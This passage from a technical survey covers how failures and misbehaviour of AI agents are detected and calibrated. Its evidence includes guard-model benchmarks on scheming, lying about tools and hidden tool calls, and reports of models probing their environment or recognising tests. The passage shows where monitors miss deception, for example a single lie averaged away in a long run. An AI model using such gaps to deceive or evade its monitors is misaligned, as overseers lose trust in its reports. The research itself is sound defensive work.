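The 95% confidence interval for the activation distance is 0.708 to 0.857, and it outperforms transcript length and text similarity by statistically significant margins. The judge labelled 99% of the runs as failures, and its probabilities ranked the runs no better than chance. It had only the transcript, and a successful run can end with the same polite hand-off as a failed one.

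The number of steps is a more serious competing explanation. On airline tasks, failing agents tend to work longer before they give up, and counting their steps predicts failure almost as well as the activations do. A longer run also has more chances to include an outlying step, so the maximum tends to rise with the number of steps, and part of the activation score may just reflect run length. When Naagarajan and Streif removed the effect of transcript length, the AUROC fell from 0.787 to 0.679. Correcting for the number of steps would have been a harder test. On retail tasks, activations clearly predict failure better than either transcript length or the number of steps, but only 18 retail runs succeeded.

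The detector may have another small advantage. The 660 runs appear to be four attempts at each of 165 tasks. Each successful run was compared with a reference that excluded that run but could include other successes on the same task. Those could make the run look more normal than a success on a new task would.

Still, activations have a practical advantage over text. When a smaller open model replaced GPT-4o as the customer, the detection score fell from 0.805 to 0.547 for text similarity but rose from 0.781 to 0.810 for activation distance. An operator can't choose how customers write, so a detector that depends this much on their writing is hard to trust.

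Activations and wording also reveal different failures. In one retail run, the agent tried to exchange order #W0000000, a placeholder it had never looked up. The activation was far from normal, even though the request was worded normally. In an airline run, the agent transferred the customer to a human at its first step. This failure was detectable from the wording, but the activation looked ordinary.

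Failures with no surface sign are much harder to detect. Excluding every run in which a tool returned an error left 73 failures and 62 successes, pooled from two sets of runs. On these, activation distance had an AUROC of 0.624 (interval 0.523 to 0.720) and text similarity had an AUROC of 0.582. Naagarajan and Streif consider 0.624 the honest figure to report for such failures, which seems fair.

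False alarms would also be common. On the smaller set of runs, a combination of activations, text similarity and tool errors caught 63% of failures at a false-alarm rate of 10%. If 5% of an operator's runs fail, 1,000 runs would produce about 32 correct alarms and 95 false ones. If 1% fail, they would produce about 6 correct alarms and 99 false ones. Naagarajan and Streif therefore recommend using the scores to rank runs for human review.

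On arithmetic and financial questions, where a silent failure is a confident wrong answer, the method's AUROC ranged from 0.63 to 0.81 across seven combinations of model and task. Activations outperformed text similarity in six of the seven, but transcript length outperformed activations in two and tied with them in a third.

In all these tests, the failed and successful runs come from the same kinds of task, so a high-scoring run may still be well within both the specified and the trained range.

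### Finding the step that went wrong

In the smaller set, once a run was known to have failed, always choosing the last step found the labelled step more often than choosing the step with the highest $z_t$. The last step was correct in 88% of failed airline runs and 96% of failed retail runs, and choosing it required no reading of the run. The step with the highest $z_t$ was correct in 53% and 12%.

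The position rule does so well because most labels fall late in the run. Naagarajan and Streif replay each failed run and look for the earliest change to the database after which the correct actions can no longer produce the right result. Only 66 of 596 failures had such a step. In the others, the agent left the job undone, and the label goes by convention to the point where it gave up, usually the end of the run. When they scored only failures with a verified step, the position rule did little better than chance.

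One study proposes reporting how far a method for locating errors beats the best of three fixed guesses: the first step, the middle one and the last. In its tests, six of 30 combinations of method and test set beat the fixed guesses after a correction for multiple testing. All six involved errors in mathematical solutions, not agent runs. Some published systems do beat the fixed guesses on a separate collection of failed agent runs. The best of them is right 52% of the time, compared with 16% for always naming the first step. Locating an agent's mistake is therefore possible, but an accuracy figure is hard to interpret without the fixed-guess baseline.

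### Unfamiliar kinds of misbehaviour

Besides fairly mild failures such as giving up, developers want to catch deception and manipulation, including kinds they have not foreseen. Their usual tool is a guard model, a classifier trained on examples of safe and unsafe conversations. Testing an existing guard model on new kinds of misbehaviour is difficult, because its developers have probably already trained it on most known kinds.

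Feng, Srivastava and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking and Improving Monitors for Out-Of-Distribution Alignment Failure in LLMs*, avoided this problem by training their own guard models on a dataset that leaves out seven kinds of misbehaviour, which they kept for testing. They call the benchmark MOOD (Misalignment Out Of Distribution).

They added two detectors to the guard model. One is the Mahalanobis distance of the guard model's final-layer activations from those of safe training conversations. The other is perplexity, which is high when a language model trained on the safe conversations predicts the new text badly. The combined score is

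$$S = S_{\text{guard}} + \lambda\, S_{\text{detector}},$$

where $\lambda$ is the largest weight that does not reduce the detection of familiar unsafe conversations. This choice uses none of the seven held-out kinds. The alarm threshold allows false alarms on 1% of familiar safe conversations. The table shows the percentage of unsafe conversations that each combination caught, using Gemma 2 9B, a mid-sized open model.

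| Test set | Guard model alone | With Mahalanobis | With both detectors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar misbehaviour | 90.8 | 91.3 | 91.1 |
| Jailbreaks (prompts that get round safety training) | 46.3 | 64.7 | 70.0 |
| Lying about missing or failed tools | 0.6 | 2.7 | 0.7 |
| Hiding tool calls from the user | 2.8 | 8.5 | 2.2 |
| Insecure code | 0.0 | 1.8 | 0.6 |
| Scheming | 37.1 | 47.7 | 51.4 |
| Extreme flattery | 49.9 | 53.8 | 59.9 |
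| Controlling the user | 82.7 | 87.8 | 89.7 |
| Average of all eight | 38.8 | 44.8 | 45.7 |
| Average of the seven unfamiliar kinds | 31.3 | 38.1 | 39.2 |

Feng and colleagues report that average detection rose from 39% to 45%. These averages match the figures for all eight sets, including the familiar misbehaviour that the guard model already caught. On the seven unfamiliar kinds alone, detection is lower but the gain is slightly larger. The gain also compares well with that from using a bigger model. In another model family, the best combination with 1.5 billion parameters did at least as well as a guard model twenty times its size used alone.

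However, detection stayed below 9% on the two kinds of deceptive tool use, which matter most for agents. With both detectors, the system caught 0.7% of the lies about tools and flagged 1% of familiar safe conversations, which is slightly worse than flagging conversations at random.

Feng and colleagues machine-translated 500 safe conversations into Swahili to test harmless but unfamiliar text. The guard model alone flagged none of them. Adding perplexity raised the share flagged to 10.9%, and adding the Mahalanobis distance raised it to 98.4%. The distance detector correctly detected that the text was unlike its training data, but it responded far more strongly to a change of language than to an assistant lying about its tools.

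Adding 20 Swahili conversations to the detector's reference data cut the false alarms to 7.6% and left the average detection rate at 44.8%. This repair needs little data, but someone first has to notice the problem and check that the flagged conversations are harmless, then repeat this for each new unfamiliar language or topic. It may also make the detector less sensitive to harmful conversations in Swahili, which the experiment did not test.

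A less sensitive alternative avoided most of these false alarms. Feng and colleagues asked a language model how certain it was that each conversation met a set of written principles, and combined its answer with the guard model's score. Average detection across all eight sets was 41.2%, and only 1.1% of the Swahili conversations triggered an alarm.

### What averaging hides

Deceptive tool use is hard for the perplexity detector to catch, partly because the detector averages over every token and the deception may take up only one sentence of a long conversation. If 990 tokens score 2 and the ten tokens of a lie score 10, the average is 2.08. Feng and colleagues found that perplexity worked better on flattery, where unusual words appear throughout the response.

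Averaging a text's token activations can remove the difference between normal and abnormal texts. *AP-OOD* (Hofmann, Huber and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which each text has two tokens and each token's activation has two numbers. In normal texts, one token's activation is near (1, 1) and the other's is near (−1, −1). In abnormal texts, they are near (−1, 1) and (1, −1). Both averages are about (0, 0), so no distance formula applied to them can separate the two kinds of text.

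AP-OOD replaces the plain average with attention pooling, a weighted average whose weights depend on the tokens themselves:

$$\bar z = \sum_s a_s z_s, \qquad a_s = \frac{e^{\beta\, w^\top z_s}}{\sum_r e^{\beta\, w^\top z_r}}.$$

Here $z_s$ is the activation of token $s$, $w$ is a direction the detector learns, and $\beta$ controls how much more weight goes to tokens that point in that direction. Take $w = (1, 1)$ and $\beta = 1$. In a normal text, the token at (1, 1) gets a weight of 0.98, so $\bar z$ is about (0.96, 0.96) and $w^\top \bar z$ is 1.93. In an abnormal text, the two tokens get equal weights and $w^\top \bar z$ is 0. The detector squares the difference between $w^\top \bar z$ for a new text and for the pooled normal data, which gives about 0 for the normal text and 3.7 for the abnormal one.

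The full method adds up these squared differences over many learned directions. Training adjusts the directions so that normal texts score low, and an extra term in the objective keeps $w$ from shrinking to zero, where every text would score zero. With $\beta = 0$, all tokens count equally, and with enough directions the method becomes the ordinary Mahalanobis distance on averages.

Hofmann and colleagues tested AP-OOD on a model trained to summarise BBC news, using texts from four other sources as the unfamiliar cases. With a threshold that accepted 95% of familiar texts, the Mahalanobis distance on averaged activations missed 39.7% of the unfamiliar texts, the best earlier method missed 27.8%, and AP-OOD missed 4.7%. The improvement was much smaller for a model that translates English into French, where the best earlier method missed 77.1% and AP-OOD missed 70.4%. They did not test agents,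 and most of the experiments used older kinds of language model, so it is unclear whether AP-OOD would catch a single lie in a long agent run.

The detector in SILENT-Bench avoids averaging by using one token per step and the highest-scoring step in each run. Taking the maximum suits an agent that gives up at one moment, but it isn't always the best choice. Naagarajan and Streif compared ways of combining steps on 13 datasets, and the maximum was best or tied for best on only three. On several sets of arithmetic problems, averaging the three highest step scores worked better. They suggest this is because a wrong answer disturbs several steps mildly.

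### Written reasoning and tool logs

Operators who use a model over the internet usually cannot access its activations but may be able to see its written reasoning. Kazeev and Ustyuzhanin's *The Geometry of Reasoning Failure* places each chunk of reasoning on a scale from high-level planning to fine detail. The positions form a curve over the course of a run, and a classifier uses the curve's shape to predict failure.

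The AUROC was 0.89 on software-engineering agents. This isn't comparable with the 0.787 for activations, since the tasks differ and the classifier learned from labelled failures. Kazeev and Ustyuzhanin also had a model make five attempts at each of a set of olympiad-style science problems. Using the scores to set aside weak attempts raised accuracy from 58.2% to 68.0%. By their figures, always choosing the best of the five attempts would have reached about 83%. The scores also beat a baseline that used only the length of the reasoning. But the method failed on a set of multiple-choice science questions and on the reasoning of another model, Qwen3-30B, so an operator would have to retest it for each model and type of problem.

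The log of tool calls can also provide a signal. Fernandez (2026), in *From Admission to Invariants*, simulated an agent whose mix of calls gradually changed. Reading and querying fell from 72% of calls to 26%, while writing and sending rose from 20% to 70%. No single call broke a rule, so a system that checked calls one by one raised no alarm, but a comparison with the starting mix showed the change. The agents in these tests were simulations or followed fixed rules, and a real agent's mix of calls may also change harmlessly because its users ask for different things.

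Written reasoning may become less useful for monitoring as models improve. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, reports that Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. Monitoring activations directly is therefore more urgent, and Anthropic already does this in production. Its monitors build on tools that translate activations into text, but Lindsey does not yet consider these tools reliable enough to be the main line of defence.

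Fraser-Taliente and colleagues train one copy of a language model to describe an activation in words and a second copy to rebuild the activation from that description, rewarding accurate reconstruction. When they used this method to audit Claude Opus 4.6, the descriptions revealed cases in which the model represented its situation as a test without stating this in its output. Such descriptions may help a reviewer understand why an activation flagged by a distance measure is unusual.

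### Rewording the request

Anyone who can run an agent can reword a request and see whether the agent's behaviour changes. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) uses the term "prompt robustness" for behaviour that stays stable when requests are reworded.

In *Lost in the Request*, Chen, Dutt and colleagues (2026) tested email assistants by varying the style of a request or the variety of English, while keeping the information requested, the available evidence and the expected result the same. Indirect requests reduced performance on all three benchmarks, and formal requests reduced it on the two that involved tool-using agents. The agents mainly left out required actions and did not take more unsupported ones. Most failures in SILENT-Bench are also omissions, which a user who sees only a fluent reply could easily miss.

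*AgentDiff* (2026) found that what it calls meaning-bearing rewrites changed the final answer more often than equally severe changes of presentation, by about 20 percentage points. Sometimes the agent's first action stayed the same while its later reasoning diverged, so comparing only the first tool call is not enough. A changed answer counts as an error only if the rewrite left the task unchanged, which is harder to guarantee for meaning-bearing rewrites than for a new layout.

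Rewording the instructions can also change how an agent appears in a safety test. *Read and Ignore* (2026) describes agents that received either complete freedom or no goal at all. In 80 runs with reworded instructions, most behaviour stayed the same, but one model went from probing the limits of its environment on about three turns per run to hardly ever doing so. A tester who had used only the new wording would have concluded that the model did not probe.

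Some differences would appear even without rewording, because language models usually choose their words partly at random. In *Semantic Invariance in Agentic AI*, de Zarzà, de Curtò and colleagues (2026) therefore included an unchanged copy among the eight versions of each of their 19 reasoning problems. They counted a response as stable if its similarity to a reference solution changed by less than 0.05. The most stable of the seven models, Qwen3-30B-A3B, gave stable responses 79.6% of the time. However, its solutions were the least similar to the reference solutions among the two Qwen3 and two Hermes models, and stability across these four rose steadily as similarity fell, so an agent can score well on stability by giving consistently mediocre solutions. The study covers only answers and reasoning, so it doesn't show how often tool calls would change.

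Deciding whether two responses are equivalent is itself difficult. *From Untestable to Testable* (2026), which draws on about 560,000 tests of three language models, warns that a paraphrase may accidentally change the meaning and that two different outputs may both be acceptable. Any mistakes in the similarity measure then affect the test result. With tool-using agents, a tester can partly avoid this problem by running each version in a separate copy of the environment and comparing the final databases. Two agents that look up a customer in a different order but make the same booking would then count as equivalent.

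To detect out-of-range live requests by rewording them, an operator would need such a copy or would have to compare the proposed tool calls before any takes effect. Disagreement between versions would also have to be more common on out-of-range requests than on ordinary ones. The email results suggest it may not be, since an ordinary request can go wrong just because the user was polite.

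## Turning scores into alarms

Some disagreement between versions of a request is normal, as is some distance from the training data or some error in a forward model's predictions. An operator therefore has to decide how high a score must be before the agent stops or asks for help.

### What calibration promises

Suppose an operator has 99 calibration flights and raises an alarm when the conformal p-value is at most $\alpha = 0.05$. A new flight then triggers an alarm if its score is higher than the fifth-highest calibration score.

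This limits false alarms if a normal new flight is exchangeable with the calibration flights, meaning that every ordering of the 100 flights is equally likely. The new flight's score is then equally likely to have any rank, so it exceeds the threshold at most 5% of the time. This holds even if the scores don't follow a bell curve or the detector is poor. A detector that produced random numbers would have the same false-alarm rate, but it would also catch only 5% of faults.

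The 5% is an average over all the calibration sets the operator might have collected. For about nine sets in ten, the long-run rate lies between 2% and 9%. *E-valuator* (Sadhuka, Prinster and colleagues, 2025), a method for monitoring language-model agents, uses a stricter threshold that keeps the rate below $\alpha$ with a chosen probability. If $\alpha$ is 5% and the probability is 95%, the threshold with 99 flights is the second-highest calibration score instead of the fifth-highest. With fewer than 59 flights, even the highest score isn't strict enough, so the method never raises an alarm.

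When there are few calibration runs, small shortcuts in setting the threshold can noticeably raise the false-alarm rate. *Robot-WATCHDOG* (2026), which describes a failure detector for robots, uses a plain quantile of the calibration scores without counting the new case, and so treats its error level as approximate. With ten runs and a target of 10%, a plain quantile sets the threshold at the second-highest score. A new normal run has a 2/11 chance, or about 18%, of exceeding it.

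### From steps to whole episodes

Suppose an operator pools the 49,500 steps of 99 flights and sets a threshold that 1% of them exceed. If steps were independent, the probability of at least one false alarm in a 500-step flight would be

$$1 - 0.99^{500} \approx 0.993.$$

Real steps depend on each other, so the true figure is probably lower, but the pooled rate isn't enough to work out how much lower. With the same rate per step, about 1% of flights raise a false alarm if all 495 steps above the threshold come from one gusty flight, but every flight raises one if five come from each. *Detecting Object Tracking Failure via Sequential Hypothesis Testing* (2026) makes the general point that anyone who keeps checking a p-value and stops when it looks significant will make more false discoveries than the p-value suggests.

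Calibrating on whole episodes fixes this. *Foundational World Models Accurately Detect Bimanual Manipulator Failures* (Ward, Ho and colleagues, 2026) smooths the scores within each robot episode and keeps only the highest. The calibration is then valid however the steps within an episode depend on each other, as long as the episodes are exchangeable. *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (2026) also calibrates on whole episodes for this reason, and bounds the probability of a false alarm at any point in a successful episode.

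Calibrating on each run's highest score makes the monitor less sensitive. The threshold has to exceed the highest score in almost every normal flight, which for a lander probably comes at touchdown, so a small fault in mid-air may never push the score over it. A threshold that varies over the episode can help, but only if the designer still calibrates it on whole runs. Römer, Kobras and colleagues (2025), in *Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies*, tested a monitor on five robot tasks with target false-alarm rates between 1% and 10%. The monitor flagged 35% of successful runs when they calibrated each time step separately, and 13% when they used a constant threshold based on each run's highest score.

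Even 13% is above the target. Some successful test runs took place in deliberately altered conditions that the calibration runs didn't include. Römer and colleagues also trained part of the monitor on the calibration runs, which tends to make the calibration scores too low.

Whole-episode calibration can't correct for differences between calibration and deployment. Ward and colleagues warn that worn hardware, drifting sensors and changes in operators' behaviour undermine the guarantee. *Hide-and-Seek in Trajectories* (2026) notes that exchangeability is only approximate when a robot faces a task missing from calibration. The guarantee also applies to the average over all runs, not to each kind of run, as *Control Barrier–Value Functions under Partial Observability* (2026) points out for a similar method. If a tenth of normal flights start with a hard push, the overall false-alarm rate could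 be 5% even with false alarms on 32% of those flights and 2% of the others.

### Adding up small deviations

A weakening engine may produce many slightly high scores and no extreme one. The cumulative sum, or CUSUM, which Page introduced in 1954, adds them up. In the form that Mittag and colleagues use, it is

$$g_t = \max(0,\; g_{t-1} + e_t - \nu - k),$$

where $e_t$ is the score at step $t$, $\nu$ is its normal average and $k$ is an allowance for ordinary variation.

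Suppose the normal average is 1, the allowance is 0.5 and the alarm threshold is 5. If a weak engine raises the average score to 2, the sum grows by 0.5 per step and reaches the threshold in about ten steps. A single score of 4 adds 2.5, which five steps at the normal average then remove. CUSUM therefore suits lasting faults better than brief ones. The floor at zero keeps the sum from becoming negative during a long normal flight, which would delay a later alarm.

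CUSUM still needs a calibrated threshold, which Nasvytis and colleagues set to give a target false-alarm rate on held-out transitions. But a harmless gust that raises twenty scores in a row looks much like a fault, and Danesh and Fern's *Out-of-Distribution Dynamics Detection* (2021) found "quite large" false-alarm rates with CUSUM on reinforcement-learning tasks. Calibrating on the highest value of $g_t$ in each normal flight is safer. Sadhuka and colleagues' method works for any running score, including $g_t$.

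For a system that runs continuously, designers often specify the average number of normal steps between false alarms instead. At the lander's fifty steps per second, an average of 10,000 steps means a false alarm about every 200 seconds. *Quickest Detection of Hallucination Onset* (2026), which looks for the point where a language model starts to make things up, set its detectors to the same average before comparing their delays. CUSUM raised the alarm 4.5 tokens sooner than a plain threshold on the same score. Replacing a simple scoring model with a better one had already shortened the delay by 12.9 tokens, so improving the score helped more than accumulating it.

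Adding up every score from the start of a run, without CUSUM's allowance and floor, is riskier. Römer and colleagues found that this method detected failures very late, and that it detected them mostly because failed runs last longer and so have more scores to add up. They got earlier warnings by adding up only the most recent scores.

### Multiplying evidence

An e-process is a running measure of evidence that an operator can check after every step without inflating the false-alarm rate. Suppose the lander's mirror residual should exceed some limit, a violation, on at most 10% of normal steps, whatever has happened earlier in the flight. The evidence starts at 1. The monitor multiplies it by 5.5 after each violation and by 0.5 after every other step. In normal flight the expected multiplier is at most

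$$0.1 \times 5.5 + 0.9 \times 0.5 = 1,$$

so the evidence doesn't grow on average. By a theorem called Ville's inequality, the probability that it ever reaches 20 is at most 1/20. An alarm at 20 therefore gives an error rate of 5% over the whole flight, however long it lasts. Two violations at the start are enough, because $5.5^2$ is 30.25.

Kurečka, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2026), in *Anytime-Valid Monitoring of Robust Stochastic Models*, describe such a monitor as a gambler who repeatedly stakes everything against the claim that the system is normal. Fair bets keep false alarms rare, but the choice of bet determines how quickly the monitor detects a fault. If the true violation rate is $q$, the logarithm of the evidence changes on average by

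$$q \log 5.5 + (1-q)\log 0.5$$

per step. This is positive only when $q$ is above about 29%. At 55%, the rate for which these multipliers are best, an alarm takes about five steps. At 20%, twice the permitted rate, the evidence shrinks and most flights never trigger an alarm.

Multipliers of 2 and 8/9 are also fair, and at a violation rate of 20% the running total reaches 20 after about 67 steps. An operator who doesn't know the rate in advance can run both bets and average their totals. The average is still a valid e-process, and using it delays the alarm by only about 16 steps in this case. Kurečka and colleagues average 300 bets in the same way. In one test, an agent moved along a line of 13 cells in a wind that its model didn't include. Their monitor took about 350 steps to raise an alarm, compared with 130 for a monitor given the wind in advance and about 2,100 for one that estimated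 each transition separately.

A bet must also be based on the right information. One kind of monitor in the study used only the probability that the model had given to each outcome. When the agent moved left and right equally often, the wind made the more likely outcome happen more often in one direction and less often in the other. These effects cancelled out, so the monitor could not detect the wind.

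Fairness is hard to satisfy. If a gust makes violations cluster, the rate just after a violation may be 60% when the overall rate is 10%, and the bet is no longer fair. *When the Martingale Never Stops Firing* (2026) replayed data from real forecasting systems through e-detectors, which adapt e-processes to watch for changes. The e-detectors raised an alarm in all 135 runs at every threshold tested. The paper recommends that anyone who claims a false-alarm guarantee also report how often the deployed monitor fires on clean data.

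A long normal flight can delay the alarm for a later fault, because the evidence shrinks while the lander behaves normally. After 500 steps with violations at 10%, the evidence in the lander example is typically around $10^{-98}$. A fault that raised the rate to 55% would then need about 370 more steps to trigger an alarm. CUSUM avoids this delay with its floor at zero. An e-process can be restarted in the same way, but according to *Nonparametric Change-Point Detection for Modern Data* (2026), the guarantee doesn't automatically cover the maximum or sum of many restarted processes. The operator has to weight them or divide the permitted error among them.

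For language-model agents, the multipliers usually have to come from data. Sadhuka and colleagues use a second model's score for each step to estimate how much more likely the scores so far would be in a failed run than in a successful one. Ville's inequality would set the alarm threshold if this ratio were exact. With the estimated ratio, a threshold based on a variant of the inequality sometimes produced more false alarms than permitted, so they set the threshold from the highest value each successful run reaches instead. On a set of trivia questions with a permitted false-alarm rate of 40%, this method caught 78% of failures and flagged 31% of successes. Calibrating the second model's raw scores in the same way caught only 36% of failures and flagged 12% of successes.

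### Combining signals

A geometric signal and an invariance signal can miss different faults, which is a reason to use both. Suppose each has a false-alarm rate of 5% and misses 30% of faults. The table compares two ways to combine them, both when their errors are independent and when their errors always coincide.

| Alarm when | False alarms, independent | False alarms, identical | Misses, independent | Misses, identical |
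|---|---|---|---|---|
| Either is high | 9.75% | 5% | 9% | 30% |
| Both are high | 0.25% | 5% | 51% | 30% |

Correlation between the two signals affects false alarms on normal flights and misses on faulty ones, and it may differ between the two kinds of flight. A rare but harmless state might raise both the distance and the mirror residual, while a weak engine raises neither. Whatever the correlation, an operator who alarms on either signal can keep the overall false-alarm rate to at most 5% by setting each signal's threshold to give a rate of 2.5%.

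Fisher's method multiplies the p-values and converts the product into a new p-value. It can raise an alarm when two signals are moderately unusual, as well as when one is extreme. For example, two p-values of 0.09 combine to about 0.047, which triggers an alarm at the 5% level, although neither would alone. As in CODiT, the calculation assumes that the p-values are independent. If the two signals were identical, the true false-alarm rate would be 9.3% instead of 5%. With 20 p-values, the number that Kaur and colleagues combined in most of their video tests, the rate could reach 25% if all were identical.

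The simplest remedy is to treat the combined value as an ordinary score and calibrate it on whole normal flights. This restores the 5% limit for both Fisher's method and a weighted sum, however correlated the signals are. But in a weighted sum, a low score can still hide a high one, as in the average of ACTI and a distance.

Römer and colleagues provide the closest evidence from working agents, though neither of their signals is a broken symmetry. One measures how unfamiliar an observation is in the policy's internal features, and the other how uncertain the policy's next actions are. With constant thresholds, raising an alarm only when both signals crossed them caught 59% of failures and flagged 13% of successful runs. Raising an alarm when either did caught 93% of failures and flagged 57% of successful runs. It also gave the warning earlier, after 20% of the maximum run length instead of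 45%. If the successful runs had been exchangeable with the calibration runs, the "either" rule should have flagged at most about 11% of them. An unfamiliar scene is often harmless, so their preference for requiring both signals is reasonable when false alarms cause serious problems. Requiring both would be a poor choice for the lander if one signal could not detect an important fault.

### Can a detector limit its misses?

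Calibration on normal cases limits false alarms, but operators often care more about misses. Prashant and colleagues state a guarantee about misses, that their detector should catch at least a share $1-\delta$ of abnormal transitions. Five networks reconstruct each new state from the one before it, and the detector flags a transition when all five errors reach a threshold. With $\delta = 0.05$, the threshold is so low that one network alone would flag 95% of normal transitions. Requiring all five to agree would reduce this to 77% if their errors were independent, and not at all if they were identical. Prashant and colleagues acknowledge that the false-alarm rate is high.

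They calibrate on normal transitions only and don't prove the detection rate. For a single network, the promised rate would follow if abnormal errors were generally at least as large as normal ones, but the paper doesn't state this assumption. A frozen sensor might violate it, since readings that never change may be easy to reconstruct. Even if the assumption holds, requiring all five networks to agree weakens the guarantee, because networks that each miss 5% of abnormal transitions could together miss 25%. On a lander with altered physics or disturbed commands, the detector had an AUROC of 0.76, compared with 0.66 for the best alternative. That is a useful improvement, but AUROC doesn't measure whether the detector reaches the promised rate at a given $\delta$.

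No method can guarantee a low miss rate against every possible shift. A detector with a 5% false-alarm rate accepts 95% of normal cases, and a shift may just make some of those accepted cases more common. If a faulty launcher gave every lander the same hard push, one that also occurs in normal flights, the distribution of flights would change greatly, but a detector that accepted this push would raise no alarm.

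A more modest aim is to detect cases that never occur in normal operation. Garov and Chaudhuri (2025) proved in *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection* that even this isn't always possible. They asked when a detector that learns only from normal cases can make its total error as small as desired, given enough data.

| Assumption | Learnable? | Known limit on the data needed? |
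|---|---|---|
| Normal and abnormal cases don't overlap | No | No |
| A minimum gap separates them | Yes | If the normal region has a limited size |
| No overlap, and one of the two has a smooth density | Yes | If the normal region has a limited size |
| No overlap, and the normal region is convex | Not with two or more variables | No |
| As above, and normal cases have a density | Yes | No |

The problem with the first assumption is that any finite set of flights leaves gaps, and the data can't show whether a gap contains faults or normal states that the agent hasn't visited yet. Knowing a minimum distance $\tau$ between normal states and faults solves this. Any state within $\tau$ of a normal one must be normal, so a nearest-neighbour detector with its threshold at $\tau$ misses no faults, and its false alarms become rarer as it collects more data.

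The lander doesn't clearly satisfy any of these conditions. An engine that is 1% weak produces transitions very close to normal ones, so there may be no minimum gap. A convex region contains the straight line between any two of its points, but leg contact can't take values between 0 and 1. Delayed readings, taken one at a time, overlap completely with normal states. Garov and Chaudhuri suggest that detectors often work in practice because real data and benchmarks have favourable properties. A designer who wants a limit on misses therefore has to specify which faults the limit covers.

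### Judging by the task

Farid, Veer and colleagues (2021), in *Task-Driven Detection of Distribution Shifts with Statistical Guarantees for Robot Learning*, avoid part of the problem by counting a shift only if it makes the robot perform worse. They train a policy together with an upper bound $\bar C$ on its expected cost in the training environments, where each cost is between 0 and 1. The robot then works in $n$ new environments. If its average cost there is $C_{\text{new}}$, the detector declares a harmful shift when

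$$C_{\text{new}} - \sqrt{\frac{\ln(1/\delta')}{2n}} - \bar C > 0.$$

The square root allows for sampling error in a small sample. The false-alarm rate is at most $\delta + \delta'$, where $\delta$ is the probability that the bound $\bar C$ is wrong.

In one experiment, a robot arm learned to pick up mugs, with a bound of 10% on its failure rate. With $\delta = 0.01$ and $\delta' = 0.04$, the detector would need six failures in ten attempts, or 23 in 100, to detect a shift. When bowls replaced the mugs, it detected a shift after four attempts in simulation and three on a real arm. In a drone simulation, two ordinary detectors also responded to changes that didn't affect performance, but this one did not.

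The method can also classify conditions as safe, meaning no worse than in training, with a separate limit on how often it does so wrongly. This limits misses, but the detector can also return "unknown", which doesn't count as a miss and will usually be the result for a good policy. With the same error allowance, the mug robot would need at least 161 attempts without a failure before the detector could classify its conditions as safe.

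The guarantee assumes that the new environments are independent draws from one distribution and that the robot learns its cost after each episode. It also applies only to a number of trials fixed in advance, so recalculating after every attempt brings back the problem of repeated testing. For a lander, the evidence would consist largely of crashes, so the method could stop a fleet from continuing in bad conditions but couldn't save the flight in progress.

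### When most alarms are false

Farid and colleagues describe their 5% limit as the probability that a declared shift is false. Their theorem limits something else, the probability that harmless conditions trigger a declaration. The two can be far apart when failures are rare, as in the SILENT-Bench example. If a share $\pi$ of flights fail, and a monitor flags a share $d$ of the failures and a share $f$ of the successes, the share of alarms that are correct is

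$$\frac{d\pi}{d\pi + f(1-\pi)}.$$

Suppose one lander flight in 1,000 fails, and the monitor catches 90% of failures with a false-alarm rate of 5%. In 100,000 flights it raises 90 correct alarms and 4,995 false ones, so fewer than 2% of its alarms are correct. For half of them to be correct, the false-alarm rate would have to fall to about 0.09%. A conformal p-value can be that low only if there are at least about 1,100 calibration flights.

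Whether this is acceptable depends on what happens after an alarm. It may be reasonable to ask a person to glance at a screen 55 times for each real failure, but probably not to abort 55 good flights. In *When the Martingale Never Stops Firing*, the automatic response to alarms did more harm than good. Sadhuka and colleagues also found a drawback when they stopped flagged runs on a set of mathematics problems. At one setting, the agent used 16% fewer tokens, but its accuracy fell from 57% to 49%.

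## Checking that an agent stays inside a certified safe set

An alarm is easier to act on when it comes with a reason to think that safety is affected. Some designers can provide that reason by proving, before deployment, that the agent will stay within a set of safe states or leave it only rarely. The monitor then checks whether the proof still applies.

### A set the lander never leaves

Reduce the lander to its height $y$ in metres and its downward speed $v$ in metres per second. Suppose gravity pulls it down at 1.6 m/s² and the main engine can push it up at 3.6 m/s², so full thrust takes 2 m/s off its speed every second. If a touchdown at 1 m/s or less is safe, a descending craft can still land safely whenever

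$$v^2 \le 1 + 4y.$$

The speed limit is 9 m/s at a height of 20 metres, 5 m/s at 6 metres and 3 m/s at 2 metres. A craft that is hovering or climbing is also in the set, since it can brake later.

If the policy applies full thrust whenever the craft reaches the limit, the craft follows the limit down and lands at 1 m/s without leaving the set. *Input-to-State Safety With Control Barrier Functions* (2018) calls a set forward invariant when every trajectory that starts inside it stays inside. Forward invariance depends on the policy and the physics as well as the set, so the same set is not forward invariant with the engine off.

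The safe set must limit speed as well as height, because a lander one metre up and falling at 10 m/s can't stop in time. *Backup Control Barrier Functions* (2021) makes the same point about a vehicle approaching a boundary, and corrects the safe set by adding the stopping distance. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (2021) derives the same kind of curve, which gives the maximum safe speed at each distance from an obstacle.

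The mirror test uses "invariance" in a different sense. It checks the policy at a single moment, whereas forward invariance concerns whether the craft stays in the safe set over time. A policy that never fires an engine passes the mirror test but leaves the safe set, and one that always approaches from the left may stay in the set even though it fails the test. *Certified World Models* (Wang, 2026) proves a symmetry theorem for learned world models that has a similar limit. If the model and the real dynamics share an exact symmetry, the prediction error is the same for a state and all its transformed copies, but that error may be large.

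### Barrier certificates

Random gusts may make it impossible to guarantee that a lander never leaves a set. A barrier certificate limits the probability instead. It is a function $B$ that gives each state a number, roughly a level of risk, and it has to satisfy

$$B(x) \ge 0 \text{ everywhere}, \qquad B(x) \ge 1 \text{ in unsafe states}, \qquad B(x_0) \le b \text{ in starting states},$$

$$\mathbb{E}[B(x_{t+1}) \mid x_t = x] \le B(x) \text{ in safe states}.$$

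The last condition allows $B$ to rise on some steps as long as it doesn't rise on average. The probability of ever reaching an unsafe state is then at most $b$. To see why, let that probability be $p$, and freeze each run when it becomes unsafe. $B$ is at least 1 in the frozen runs and at least 0 in the others, so its average ends up at $p$ or more. But the average can't exceed its starting value, which is at most $b$.

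Without randomness, the last condition means $B$ never rises, so the states with $B \le 0.5$ form a forward-invariant set. *Control Barrier Functions* (2019) connects barrier certificates with Nagumo's theorem, an older result that a set is forward invariant if the motion never points outwards at its edge.

### Learning a certificate

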